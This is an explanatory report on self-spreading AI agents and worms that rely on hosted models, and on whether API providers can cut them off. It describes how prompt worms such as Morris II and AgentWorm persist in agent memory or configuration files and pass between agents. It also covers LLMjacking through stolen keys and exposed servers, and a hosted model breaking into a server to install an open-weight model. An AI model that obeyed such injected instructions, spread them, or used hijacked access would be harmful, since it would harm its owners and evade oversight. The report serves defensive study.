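# Self-propagating AI agents that call hosted models, and what API providers can do about them

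## How malware can depend on a hosted AI model

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers set during training, and running it takes powerful processors. Most people who use these models never hold the weights. They use a hosted model, which a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google runs on its own servers and customers pay to use over the internet. Some malware also relies on a hosted model for its reasoning, sending requests to it instead of carrying a model of its own. If such malware also copies itself from machine to machine, it needs the provider's model to spread, so the provider may be able to stop it by refusing its requests. How far this holds depends on whose access the malware uses and whether it needs a hosted model at all.

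### Models, agents and scaffolds

A model on its own only returns text. An agent is a program that lets a model use tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The ordinary code around the model, called the scaffold, holds the agent's instructions, a memory of what has happened so far, and the tools, which might run a command, read a file or send an email.

On each turn of the loop, the scaffold assembles a text from its instructions, its memory and the latest results, and sends it to the provider. This request is an API call (an API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program makes requests of another). It includes an API key, which is a secret string that identifies the calling account. The provider's server checks the key, runs the model, returns the model's text and bills the account. The scaffold reads the next action from that text, carries it out, stores the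 result and calls again.

The agent calls its model often and stops working if those calls fail. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent in which a single action can take five model calls: to plan, check the plan against past failures, choose the action, summarise the result and judge progress.

The model is far larger than the scaffold. A model with 500 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) takes up about a terabyte. An essay on the Alignment Forum, *personality self replicators*, compares this with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. The text files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, one twenty-millionth of the model's size, and anyone can download the rest of the framework for free. Even if the agent has accumulated a megabyte of notes, a slow home connection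 can upload them in about a second, while the terabyte would take more than nine days. Smaller models are still much larger than the scaffold. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used one with about 119 gigabytes of weights, which ran on two data-centre graphics processors (GPUs).

Plenty of malware involves AI without depending on it in this way. SentinelOne's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* separates malware that calls a model while it runs from malware that a model helped to write, and from the use of chatbots to write phishing emails or sort stolen data. Cutting off access to a model matters only if the malware calls it during the attack. Banning a criminal who used a model to write a virus does not affect the copies already in circulation. Attackers choose this dependence, but in the incidents that the security company Wiz reviewed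 in *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, they seem to have gained nothing they could not have got by generating the code beforehand, testing it and packing it into the malware.

### What a self-propagating agent needs

A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. Guan and colleagues divide its work into discovery (finding machines within reach), exploitation (gaining access to one of them) and replication (starting a copy there). Older worms such as WannaCry needed only these stages because they carried the whole attack as fixed code. A worm that reasons about each target also needs a model. Research at Anthropic on worms that might run small models on household devices treats setting up the model as a separate stage. *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Arntz, 2026) describes the sequence. The worm finds a device,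 gains the ability to run code on it, sets up the software for a model and continues from there. If the model is hosted, the worm can skip that setup and send a request with a working API key.

A self-propagating agent therefore needs a way onto the next machine or agent, a way to run there, and access to a model. Different parties control these three requirements.

Malware usually gets in through a software flaw, a stolen password or a careless configuration. Software makers can patch the flaw, and machine owners can install the patch, change the passwords and divide their networks so that one infected machine cannot reach the rest. If the malware targets another agent by sending it a message, whoever builds that agent and decides what it may read and do is responsible for the defence. Sometimes an agent spreads without breaking in. In an example from *personality self replicators*, an agent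 uses its owner's cloud account to rent a new server, copies its files across and starts a second instance. In that case, the hosting company can refuse to provide the server, and a bank or card company can refuse the payment.

Whoever controls the machine can stop the program from running. An owner can delete it, and a hosting company can shut the server down, but only if they notice it. They may not, because a small agent on a rented server looks much like any other web application that calls a model.

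Malware of this kind has a new requirement, which is access to a model. Only a few companies serve the most capable models, whereas patching depends on thousands of separate owners, some of whom never do it. That makes a provider a possible chokepoint, where one party can block all instances of an attack. Providers are also well placed to investigate because, as Wiz points out, the calls probably leave a log on their side.

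Removing any one of the three stops the malware from spreading further. A patched machine remains protected from that attack, but revocation, which cancels a key or account so that calls made with it fail, does not remove the malware from the infected machine, fix the original flaw or recover stolen data. A copy of the malware that has a second working key keeps operating.

### Who supplies the reasoning

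The term "AI worm" now covers both a malicious email that AI assistants forward to one another and a program that installs its own model on hacked servers. These are different problems for a provider because the malware gets its reasoning from different sources. The table shows the four main arrangements, with two rows for hijacked access because a stolen key puts the provider in a different position from an unprotected server.

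| Arrangement | Whose model access | Is a provider in the path? | Who can cut the reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions that spread between other people's agents | The agents' owners, who already pay for it | Yes, if the agents use a hosted model | The provider or the owner, but the owner's legitimate work stops too |
| Malware that carries its author's key | The author | Yes | The provider |
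| Malware that uses a stolen key | The key's rightful owner | Yes | The provider or the key's owner |
| Malware that uses an exposed model server | The server's owner | Only if the server passes requests on to a hosted model | The server's owner, and the provider if there is one |
| Malware that runs a local model | The owners of the infected machines, who supply the computing power | No | Only those who control the infected machines or their network |

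Instructions can spread between agents as text, without any program being transferred. This spread exploits prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in a document, message or web page as an instruction. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, trace this weakness to the inability of language models to reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted data. An essay by the same researchers on Schneier on Security, also titled *The Promptware Kill Chain*, explains that a system command, an email and a retrieved document all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of words that models process), and nothing in the architecture marks which of them has authority.

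An assistant that reads a malicious email may follow the instructions in it. If those instructions include copying the email into outgoing mail, the assistant can infect other assistants that read its mail. Morris II, a worm that researchers built as a demonstration, spreads this way. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a similar cycle in which a general-purpose agent receives a message through a shared channel, writes it into its own configuration file, and from then on attaches it to what it sends.

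In this case, the victim supplies the scaffold, the machine and the API key, and pays for the model calls. If the agents use a provider's model, the provider handles the worm's traffic, but it arrives as ordinary requests from paying customers. Revoking those customers' keys would stop the worm, but it would also stop whatever else they were using their agents for. It would be better for the provider to recognise the malicious text itself, though that is harder.

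A malware author who pays for model access personally is a much easier target. SentinelOne judged malware that calls a model to be "uniquely capable, adaptable, and yet also brittle". Such malware needs what SentinelOne calls "access and prompts", and has to include both in its code, so an analyst who obtains one copy can also obtain the key. The key leads to an account, and if every copy uses the same key, revoking it makes them all fail at once.

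Attackers can get around much of this by using someone else's model access without permission, through a stolen key or an unprotected server. This is usually called LLMjacking. SentinelOne found 284 different keys for Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models, in samples of PromptSteal, malware linked to the hacking group APT28. The keys had appeared in a leaked collection of credentials in 2023, two years before anyone discovered the malware. SentinelOne thinks the malware had so many keys so that it could keep working if some were blocked. Calls made with stolen keys still go through the provider, but it has many keys to revoke and can learn little about the attacker from the accounts, which belong to victims.

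An exposed model server is a self-run model or gateway that anyone on the internet can use because it lacks authentication. Sysdig, a cloud security company, cites a count of roughly 175,000 that run Ollama, a popular program for serving models. Symantec's researchers reported in October 2026 on an attack agent that searches for such servers and sends its reasoning through them or through stolen keys. Poireault (2026) writes in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that this makes the victims pay, keeps the attackers anonymous and spares them the account bans that a provider would issue. If the exposed machine runs its own copy of a model, no provider is involved and only the machine's owner can close it. If it is a gateway, which forwards requests to models elsewhere, a provider may well be answering the calls, but it receives them under the gateway owner's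 account.

Malware can avoid API providers altogether by using an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. The worm that Guan and colleagues built at the University of Toronto ran such a model on a single GPU, "with no reliance on vendor APIs that could be monitored or revoked". Infected machines too weak to run the model sent their requests over the network to infected machines that could. The Hacker News noted in its account of the experiment that containment then has to happen on the machines and networks themselves.

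Running its own model makes the malware much larger. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, point out that the weights in effect become part of the malware, unless each copy downloads them from a public hub. The hub could refuse the download, but it can't stop a model that is already running. One of the experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* objected that copying a full language model is very different from copying a small worm. Moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably attract attention.

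An agent can move between rows of the table. *personality self replicators* points out that a scaffold can switch to any model and any provider. A provider that cuts an agent off ends its own part in the attack, but whether the attack stops depends on what other access the agent can find and whether a weaker model would be good enough for the job.

### Why this is not the theft of a model

Discussions of AI self-replication have often concerned a different scenario, in which the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable available) leave the developer's control. Thieves might take the weights, or the model might copy them out itself. Either way, the thieves or the model would have to get a very large file out of a company that has reason to guard it, then find enough specialised hardware to run it. If they succeed, the developer permanently loses control of that copy. It can't cut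 off access by revoking a key, and whoever has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safety training.

When an agent copies only its scaffold, the model's weights stay with the provider. The new copy is as capable as the hosted model for as long as its API calls succeed. When they fail, the copy is only text files and code. The essay *Personality self replicators* describes this kind of spread as much less dangerous than copying the weights, and closer to computer viruses than to a runaway AI, but predicts that it will come sooner because it requires much less skill. It credits the idea to RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, which had already listed an "API only" form of replication alongside the copying of weights.

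Experiments by Air and colleagues show that an agent running on a hosted model can set up another agent that doesn't need it. Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from Anthropic, could not copy its own weights because it had no access to them. The researchers instead gave it the files of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, and told it to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install them there. It succeeded in 29 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse. Each success produced a working agent that ran on Qwen and no longer depended on Anthropic, so a provider could have intervened only during the first break-in.

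A criminal could deliberately start any of these kinds of spread. In some threat models, an AI model starts it against its developer's wishes, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats that possibility as a reason to watch for replication abilities early. Air and colleagues take both possibilities seriously, but note that the institute's evaluations had found no spontaneous attempts to replicate.

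## Four views on whether providers can stop it

Security researchers and AI companies disagree about how much it helps when a provider refuses malware's requests. Some think the provider's servers are the best place to stop an attack that relies on a hosted model. Others answer that attackers use other people's accounts, that a worm can run its own model, or that better-designed applications and well-maintained networks would do more. They often have different kinds of malware in mind, and several hold more than one of these views.

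### Every decision reaches the provider

Malware that takes orders during an attack usually gets them from a command-and-control server, which the attacker runs and defenders try to find and block. In *The Closed Quorum*, Fetterman (2026) of Cisco Talos, a security research group, describes a Windows program that has no such server. The program, which Talos named ClosedQuorum, queries up to four commercial models about what to do next and carries out the action that gets the most votes. Talos has no confirmation that anyone has used it in an attack, but its design makes each tactical decision depend on companies that the attacker does not control. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) quotes Fetterman's list of the resulting weaknesses, which includes refusals, rate limits (caps on how many requests an account may send) and the dependence on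 commercial APIs. If none of the models gives a usable answer, the program takes no action and tries again later.

The provider also receives whatever the malware has found, along with the attacker's questions about it. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) calls cloud-hosted models "a new operational dependency for adversaries". Ransomware that uses a hosted model to choose files has to send the model information about those files first. A spying tool that uses one to sort stolen documents by value has to submit the documents.

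Honeypots, decoy servers that researchers leave open so that attackers will use them, show how much a provider could learn from this traffic. A honeypot that poses as a model server gets the same requests that a provider would. Zenity Labs, a security research team that runs such decoys, points out that every request contains the agent's instructions, its tools and its target, if it has one, in readable form. Michael Clark (2026) reports in *LLMjacking evolved* that Sysdig reconstructed the full design of an attack tool this way.

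Identifying attackers is harder for a provider than for someone running a honeypot, though. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send work to a decoy, but a provider has to distinguish an attacker's requests from those of its customers, including professional network testers who write very similar instructions. Clark had the tool's complete instructions and still could not rule out that its maker had a lawful purpose.

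Outside researchers can help providers find API keys used by malware. SentinelOne's researchers spent a year searching VirusTotal, a service to which people upload suspicious files, for text with the distinctive form of an API key. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* reports more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different keys. Most were accidental leaks with no malware involved, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, but some belonged to malware. If an analyst reports such a key, the provider can cancel it even if it hasn't noticed anything odd in its own traffic.

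This side can cite providers' threat reports as evidence that they act. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic writes that in each case it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and other companies. Sharing matters because a banned attacker may just move to a competitor. The report is good evidence that providers can catch attackers, but it doesn't establish how often they do, because it can't count the operations Anthropic missed.

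### The access belongs to someone else

Researchers who study LLMjacking agree that the malware's calls reach somebody's server, but they doubt whether its operators can do much about the attacker.

Anthropic explains that a criminal who steals an API key can sell it or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and that the activity appears under the owner's name, which hides the criminal's identity. One campaign in its report ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Providers usually respond to abuse by banning the account, but in these cases the account belongs to the victim of the theft.

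Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, quotes Symantec researchers Priti More and Susmit Yenkar, who point out that running a model always uses someone's processing time or money. An attack tool may make hundreds of model calls against one target. If the attacker pays, each call adds to a bill and to a record that leads back to an account. Using a stranger's server or key avoids both, so attackers would have a reason to do it even if providers never banned anyone.

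Agents that use exposed model servers are harder to stop because there may be no provider involved. Clark describes the capacity of these servers as "unmetered and unattributed", with no quota or invoice. The activity would appear in the server's logs, but an owner who has left a server open to the internet by mistake is probably not reading them. Zenity Labs compares the situation to a botnet, a group of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely, with legitimate organisations paying for the computing power.

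Attackers can also switch from one source of reasoning to another quite easily. Most AI tools accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced, so, as Markovic explains, a single scanner can find self-run servers, company gateways and forgotten test systems. The tool that Clark examined requested open-weight models from an exposed server, along with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that the server could not have had. Clark infers that the tool's operator had simply pointed it at a free server instead of a paid service. Gateways are especially valuable because they hold keys for other services. Microsoft (2026) lists model-provider keys among the assets that attackers could reach in a campaign against AI systems, so one break-in may give attackers access to several providers.

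ClosedQuorum goes further and routinely queries several providers. Decipher quotes Fetterman as explaining that using four providers makes a decision more likely even when one or two do not respond. If one company refuses the program's requests, the program loses only one vote. All four would have to refuse to stop it, and they are based in different countries and have no obvious arrangement for acting together.

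These arguments differ in strength. A provider has no power over an exposed server that runs its own model. But it can cancel a stolen key, and the rightful owner has strong reason to help because the owner is paying for its use. The theft still gives the attacker time, which may be enough for a worm if it can reach new machines, and perhaps new keys, before anyone cancels the old one.

### The worm can run its own model

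Guan and colleagues, the Toronto researchers, challenge the idea of a chokepoint most directly. They call vendors' controls, including service refusal, content filtering and rate limits, "structurally irrelevant" to the worm they built. A worm that does its reasoning on infected machines sends the vendor nothing to refuse or filter, so better filters would make no difference.

Guan and colleagues argue that small, freely available models can be dangerous, so controlling only the largest models would not be enough. They cite as evidence the Toronto worm, which spread through a test network using a small model. Public debate had concentrated on the largest models, and many people had dismissed small ones as too weak to be dangerous.

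They also argue that such a worm changes the economics of attack. Criminals now concentrate on valuable targets because a serious attack takes time and computing power. A worm that runs its model on its victims' hardware costs its author almost nothing for each additional machine, so even a machine with nothing valuable on it becomes worth attacking as a step towards the next. The worm will have more hardware to use as more consumer devices become able to run models.

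People at providers have joined the debate too. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, announced the Toronto result in *Import AI 467* with the words "Self-sustaining and self-replicating AI viruses are here". Anthropic published its own warning in October 2026, which Ahmed (2026) reported in *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Power Self-Spreading AI Worms*. A company that sells access to closed models may benefit commercially when people worry about models that anyone can download.

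On this view, providers can cut off some malware today, but that ability will matter less each year. For that to happen, small models only need to be good enough to break into badly maintained machines, even if the best hosted models remain better. Those machines get harder to break into only as fast as their owners improve them.

Other experts think the Toronto result supports less than this. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, described it as "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment" in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*. The test network had many deliberately vulnerable machines with no active defences. In addition, the operators whom Symantec and Zenity caught in 2026 went looking for other people's models, although they could have downloaded one. They may have only wanted free computing power.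 But if they wanted a better model than they could run themselves, attackers would still lose something without access to hosted models.

### The better defences are in applications and networks

The researchers who built Morris II, a demonstration worm that spreads between email assistants, told OpenAI and Google about it before publishing, but they say on their project page that the problem is not those companies' responsibility. In their account, the models work as intended, and the worm exploits bad design in the system of connected applications. The flaw is that an application reads text from strangers and then lets the model's output decide what it does next.

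They compare the worm with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field meant for something like a name. The application passes the text to the database, which executes it. Programmers dealt with this mostly by changing how applications build their queries. Few people thought the database company should watch all queries and work out which came from criminals.

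*AgentWorm* makes a similar diagnosis of a general-purpose agent. The infected agent "follows a coherent reasoning process that the architecture fails to constrain", unlike in a conventional jailbreak, where someone talks a model out of its safety training. The surrounding software loads certain files into the agent's instructions at the start of every session without checking them, so a malicious line in one of those files has the same authority as the owner's wishes. A provider would find little to object to in a model that follows its configuration, but the software's maintainers could stop the agent from rewriting that configuration.

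*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends several measures for chains of infected agents, including making configuration unchangeable, revoking the agents' credentials, dividing up the network, isolating infected machines and restoring them from protected backups. The paper argues that these measures work even when defenders don't fully understand what triggers the malicious behaviour. This is an advantage over filtering malicious text, which requires a provider to have some idea of what it is looking for.

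The comparison with SQL injection has a weakness, however. A programmer can tell a database which part of a query is data, but language models, as Brodt and colleagues argue, have no equally reliable way to separate data from instructions. Application designers therefore can't remove the flaw completely. They can limit what a deceived agent can do, for example by requiring a person to approve each outgoing email, but this makes the agent less useful. Training a model to resist malicious instructions is the developer's job, and the developer is often also the provider, so it seems too generous to say that these companies have no responsibility.

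For worms that break into machines, this side recommends familiar measures. Bob Hutchins, who teaches courses on AI strategy at Lipscomb University, told Live Science that patching software promptly, strong passwords and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) still help. Agee thought even basic monitoring could flag some of the Toronto worm's behaviour. Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity at the Open Institute of Technology, disagreed about patching: "Patch one hole, and it finds another."

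Vazdar is right that no single patch would stop such a worm. But the worm relied on publicly known weaknesses, careless settings and reused passwords, and discovered no new flaws, so each fix an owner makes leaves it with fewer ways in. Guan and colleagues recommend faster patching and divided networks. Every machine in their test could reach every other, and they expect that even basic divisions would have limited the spread substantially.

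Experts who commented on an earlier replication experiment supported this emphasis for another reason. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that the realistic near-term concern is criminals who use agents "to accelerate familiar attack chains", rather than a frontier model at large on the internet. He considered self-replication probably less urgent than ransomware, stolen passwords and ordinary software flaws. If the attack steps are familiar, defences against them should work wherever the planning happens. But Watkins's point also gives some support to the case for action by providers, because a human criminal needs access to a model, and a provider can ban that person's accounts and pass evidence to the police.

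### Where the views are compatible

Some of those quoted here hold several of these positions at once. Anthropic bans attackers, explains how stolen keys hide them, and warns that small models could power worms. Fetterman considers ClosedQuorum's dependence on commercial APIs a weakness, but advises defenders to watch for suspicious behaviour on the infected machine. Blocking the providers' addresses would be a poor substitute for this, because thousands of legitimate applications use them every day.

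Each view fits a particular arrangement, so the views don't contradict each other. The case for providers is strongest when malware carries its author's own API key, and the case for better application design is strongest when instructions spread between other people's agents. Applying one view to every arrangement leads to errors. For example, "structurally irrelevant" accurately describes vendors' controls over the Toronto worm but would be wrong for ClosedQuorum.

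Which arrangement attackers will settle on remains in dispute. If providers become very good at banning criminals, attackers may turn to stolen keys, and if those become scarce, to local models. A sceptic could say the bans have then achieved nothing. Defenders of the chokepoint could reply that each move leaves the attacker with something worse, such as a less reliable supply of keys or a weaker model. Evidence can count for or against both claims, because they concern what attackers would do and how much they would lose by it.

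### Five questions that divide them

1. Can malicious instructions spread between agents that people really use? If they pass through many agents with ordinary settings, even though the models' developers try to prevent it, that favours the people who want to redesign the applications. If current models usually recognise the instructions and refuse to pass them on, the companies that train and serve those models are already providing much of the defence.

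2. Has malware in real attacks depended on a hosted model? The case for providers would gain most from malware that was active on victims' machines and stopped working when a provider cancelled its key. It would lose ground if such malware carried on with commands built in beforehand, or if attackers mainly used models to write ordinary malware in advance.

3. Whose access do attackers use? Accounts that they opened and paid for themselves would leave them open to bans. If they mostly rely on stolen keys and exposed servers, Symantec, Sysdig and Zenity are right about where the chokepoint leaks, and the owners of those keys and servers have more of the work to do.

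4. How quickly can a provider recognise the malware's requests and cut them off? The comparison that matters is with the time the malware needs to reach another machine or find another key. Revocation within hours could halt a worm that takes days to cross a network. If stolen keys typically keep working for weeks, the provider will be investigating an attack that has already spread.

5. Is a small local model good enough? A worm that spread through normally defended networks, using only the hardware it found there, would confirm the Toronto researchers' view that vendors' controls are beside the point. If small models fail on such networks and attackers keep returning to hosted ones, providers will still have something to withhold.

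## Do malicious instructions spread from agent to agent?

Malicious instructions have spread from agent to agent in laboratories. Since 2024, researchers have built several prompt worms, which are injected instructions that make an agent pass the same instructions on to other agents. One works against OpenClaw, the popular open-source agent, with its ordinary settings. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have confirmed a prompt worm outside the laboratory.

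### From an injected instruction to a worm

Prompt injection works because a model cannot reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from text written by someone else. Training makes models better at ignoring injected instructions, but OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.

Most injections affect one agent once. For an injection to become a worm, the agent has to read the text, obey it and put it into something that another agent will read. The agent usually also stores the text somewhere it will look again, which gives the worm many chances to spread. Assistants do all of this in their normal work when they read mail, follow instructions, save notes and send messages. This kind of worm spreads through the model, whereas in the worms that Guan and colleagues built to break into machines, the model plans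 the attack.

Brodt and colleagues place these events in a longer sequence that they call the promptware kill chain. "Promptware" is their word for malicious prompts that work like malware, and a kill chain is a list of an attack's stages, any of which a defender might interrupt. Theirs has seven:

1. Initial access: the malicious text reaches the model, either directly or inside a web page, email, document or image.
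2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do things that its safety training would normally prevent, which is often called jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the model reveals what data, tools and accounts it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text lodges in the agent's memory or in a database that the agent consults.
5. Command and control: the agent fetches new orders from the internet, so the attacker can change the attack later.
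6. Lateral movement: the attack reaches other users, devices or agents.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets what they wanted, such as stolen data or money.

A worm is an attack that keeps repeating the sixth step. Real attacks often skip some of the other steps. In one demonstration against Google's assistant, a malicious calendar invitation led to a secret live video stream of the victim without any reconnaissance or command and control. Brodt and colleagues think nobody can reliably prevent the first step with current models, so they advise defenders to assume it will happen and to stop the attack at a later step.

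### Morris II

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) described the first prompt worm, which they named after the Morris worm of 1988. They attacked an email assistant they had written themselves, not a real product.

The assistant used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the request. It stored incoming mail in a database and, when the user wanted a draft, retrieved the stored emails most similar to the new one. A malicious email could stay in the database until the assistant retrieved it for a draft. The model would then read it, copy its instructions into the draft and add private details from other emails. Once the user sent the draft, the recipient's assistant stored it and the process repeated.

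The researchers built each test mailbox from 100 published emails of an employee of Enron, the failed energy company, plus the worm, and did this for 20 employees. They generated 3,000 drafts, mostly with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails as background, about a fifth of the replies and expanded drafts carried both the worm and some private data. The real rate may have been higher, because the researchers counted only exact copies of the instructions.

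Retrieval limited the spread more than the model did. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it picked up the malicious email 77% of the time if the email opened with a description of Enron, but 20% of the time if it opened with a generic greeting. The test also favoured the worm because a mailbox held only 101 emails, so an assistant that retrieved 20 was reading about a fifth of them. In a mailbox of several thousand, one malicious email would compete with many more emails for retrieval.

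Once retrieved, the worm copied itself well. Cohen and colleagues simulated chains of 20 employees, and the worm reproduced itself and extracted data in more than 90% of cases up to the eleventh employee. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails the model had to read. When they compared four models, the worm's success rate stayed near 100% throughout with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but dropped to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

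Morris II had two weaknesses as an attack. First, the user had to send the draft, and anyone who read it before sending could see the private data at the bottom. Second, the data went to the draft's recipient, so the attacker could embarrass people but not collect the data.

The researchers also proposed a detector called the Virtual Donkey. Because a worm has to reproduce itself, the detector measures how much of the model's output overlaps with the emails in its input, then uses a small classifier to flag suspicious overlap. This needs no further model calls. In their test, it caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless drafts.

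Those error rates make the detector look better than it would be in practice. Half of the emails in the test carried the worm. If only one in 10,000 did, the detector would raise about 150 false alarms for each worm it caught. It was also less accurate on a separate collection of Hillary Clinton's emails, and the researchers did not test it against attackers trying to evade it.

Other researchers soon reported much larger simulated outbreaks. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes one, Agent Smith, in which a malicious image in one agent's memory spread through paired conversations to almost all of up to a million simulated agents. Another, Prompt Infection, passed instructions among agents within one system. None of these studies tested the agents that people were beginning to install on their own computers.

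### AgentWorm

An OpenClaw agent runs continuously, can execute commands on its owner's machine, and takes part in group chats on services such as Telegram, Discord and WhatsApp. In *ClawWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted more than 40,000 active instances. They later expanded the study and renamed its worm AgentWorm.

The worm's instructions sit in the agent's configuration file, among startup steps that OpenClaw tells the agent to carry out without asking permission. The infected agent then runs the attacker's payload and sends the instructions to each new agent it encounters. The researchers tried three routes of infection: a link to a web page, an add-on package (a "skill") from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and text sent directly in the chat. They also tried three payloads. One collected information about the machine, one wasted its resources, and one fetched further orders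 from the web. The first and third gave AgentWorm the reconnaissance and command-and-control steps that Morris II had left out.

A trial counted as a success only if the instructions reached the configuration file, ran after a restart and spread to another agent. In the first version of the study, 85% of 180 trials succeeded, compared with 63% of 2,250 trials in the current version.

The difference probably comes from the models. The first version used only MiniMax M2.5, while the current one averages over five models, whose individual rates range from 40% to 84%. With MiniMax, the marketplace route succeeded 95% of the time in the earlier tests and 91% in the later ones, so the attack itself had hardly weakened.

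The spread depended mostly on whether an agent first accepted the instructions. In the first version, 166 of the 180 agents wrote them into the configuration file, and all 166 then passed them on. When an agent refused, it usually cited caution about changing its own configuration. No agent later removed the instructions, but the researchers checked this in only three trials, with five restarts each.

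Longer chains sometimes broke. The researchers followed five chains in which agents passed the text on directly, for up to five transfers, and three reached the end. Each model reworded the text a little, so a firm directive gradually turned into a vague suggestion. Links and marketplace packages don't have this problem because every agent receives the same file.

Zhang and colleagues also used a standard epidemic model to estimate how the worm might spread among 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others. The model assumes that owners clean infected agents, which can then be reinfected. If owners clean 5% of infected agents in each cycle, 95–97% of all agents end up infected. If they clean 50%, 37–58% end up infected. The worm dies out if owners clean 50% and each agent has only one contact. The estimates are based on applying laboratory success rates to every OpenClaw agent in existence,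 so they are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

### Controls that no observed owner had switched on

The simplest defence is a written warning in the agent's instructions. The researchers took three levels of warning from advice that OpenClaw users were already sharing and tested them with four models. General advice to be careful reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 55%. Telling the agent to treat outside content as data made little further difference, with a rate of 53%. Explicitly forbidding changes to the configuration file reduced the rate to 37%. The warning often failed because it was in the same file as the worm's instructions, with nothing to give it priority over them.

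OpenClaw also has controls that work outside the model. One restricts which commands the agent may run. Another, the sandbox, confines the agent's tools to a temporary environment whose contents disappear when the session ends. The table shows how often each stage of the attack succeeded with these controls in place.

| Setting | Reached the configuration file | Ran the payload | Spread to another agent | All three |
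|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the sandbox stopped the spread. Restricting commands kept infected agents from doing damage, but they still infected others, because OpenClaw lets an agent edit files without running a command. Zhang and colleagues call such agents asymptomatic carriers. An owner who looked only at the last column would think that restricting commands had solved the problem.

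In April 2026, the researchers collected the OpenClaw configuration files they could find on GitHub to see how many owners used these controls. They found 14 active deployments and 36 backups of configurations that people had used, and none had either control turned on. Of the 36 backups, 29 did restrict who could contact the agent, so their owners had thought about security, but that restriction doesn't help against a worm that arrives in a chat the agent has already joined.

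These 14 deployments are a small sample of more than 40,000 instances, and people who publish their configuration may be less careful than others. Even if the sample were random, finding no sandbox in it would be compatible with as many as 23% of all instances using one. But the result is plausible, since the controls are off by default and inconvenient. One owner complained that approving the agent's commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day, and relaxed the setting.

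Zhang and colleagues want OpenClaw's maintainers to turn the sandbox on by default. A sandboxed agent also loses changes that its owner wanted to keep, but the default would protect people who never read the security settings, whichever model they use.

### Spread between different kinds of agent

Hermes Agent, which a different organisation developed, shares OpenClaw's weakness. Hermes scans add-on packages before installing them, and when Zhang and colleagues tried their worm on it, the scanner blocked the original payloads every time. A reworked version succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the equivalent route on OpenClaw. Hermes also loads add-ons only when the agent needs them, which, together with the scanner, made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

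Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, went further and sent a worm from one framework to another. They studied three open-source frameworks, which they do not name because the maintainers are still working on repairs. Their program searched the frameworks' source code for stored files whose contents eventually reach the model, and found 31 kinds. One important kind is the task file that an agent checks for work on a schedule. Once malicious text is in that file, the next scheduled check triggers it without any message from the attacker.

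The worm spread from a single message through a chain of three agents in each framework, and through another chain that crossed between frameworks, without any further human action. How fast it spread depended mainly on how often the agents checked their task files.

This establishes that a worm can cross between frameworks, but gives little idea of how often one would. Zha and Wang report 100% success with both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but do not give the number of trials. Both models were already old by 2026. The study also finds that models obey malicious text more readily when it appears where the user's requests normally go than among background instructions, but describes the two rates only as "high" and "lower".

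The study's defence, called RTW-A, is more developed. It is designed to make it impossible for three events to happen in the order that a stored worm needs. First, text that an attacker has influenced enters a file. Later, the agent's software loads that file into the model. The model then takes a high-risk action, such as messaging another agent or changing a configuration file. Each event is normal on its own, and an ordinary permission system allows all three.

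The software around the model marks a file as tainted if outside content may have influenced it, and won't load a tainted file into the model while the model can take high-risk actions. Other programs can still process the file if they return only a limited answer, such as whether its format is valid. The agent can't edit its core configuration, and new entries reach its long-term memory only if they fit a fixed format with no room for free-form instructions.

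To be useful, an agent has to read some outside text that has no earlier history in a file, such as a message that has just arrived. The software lets the model read this text but then takes away the model's high-risk abilities. The model can summarise the message, but it needs approval to send anything until someone resets the agent or an outside check clears the content.

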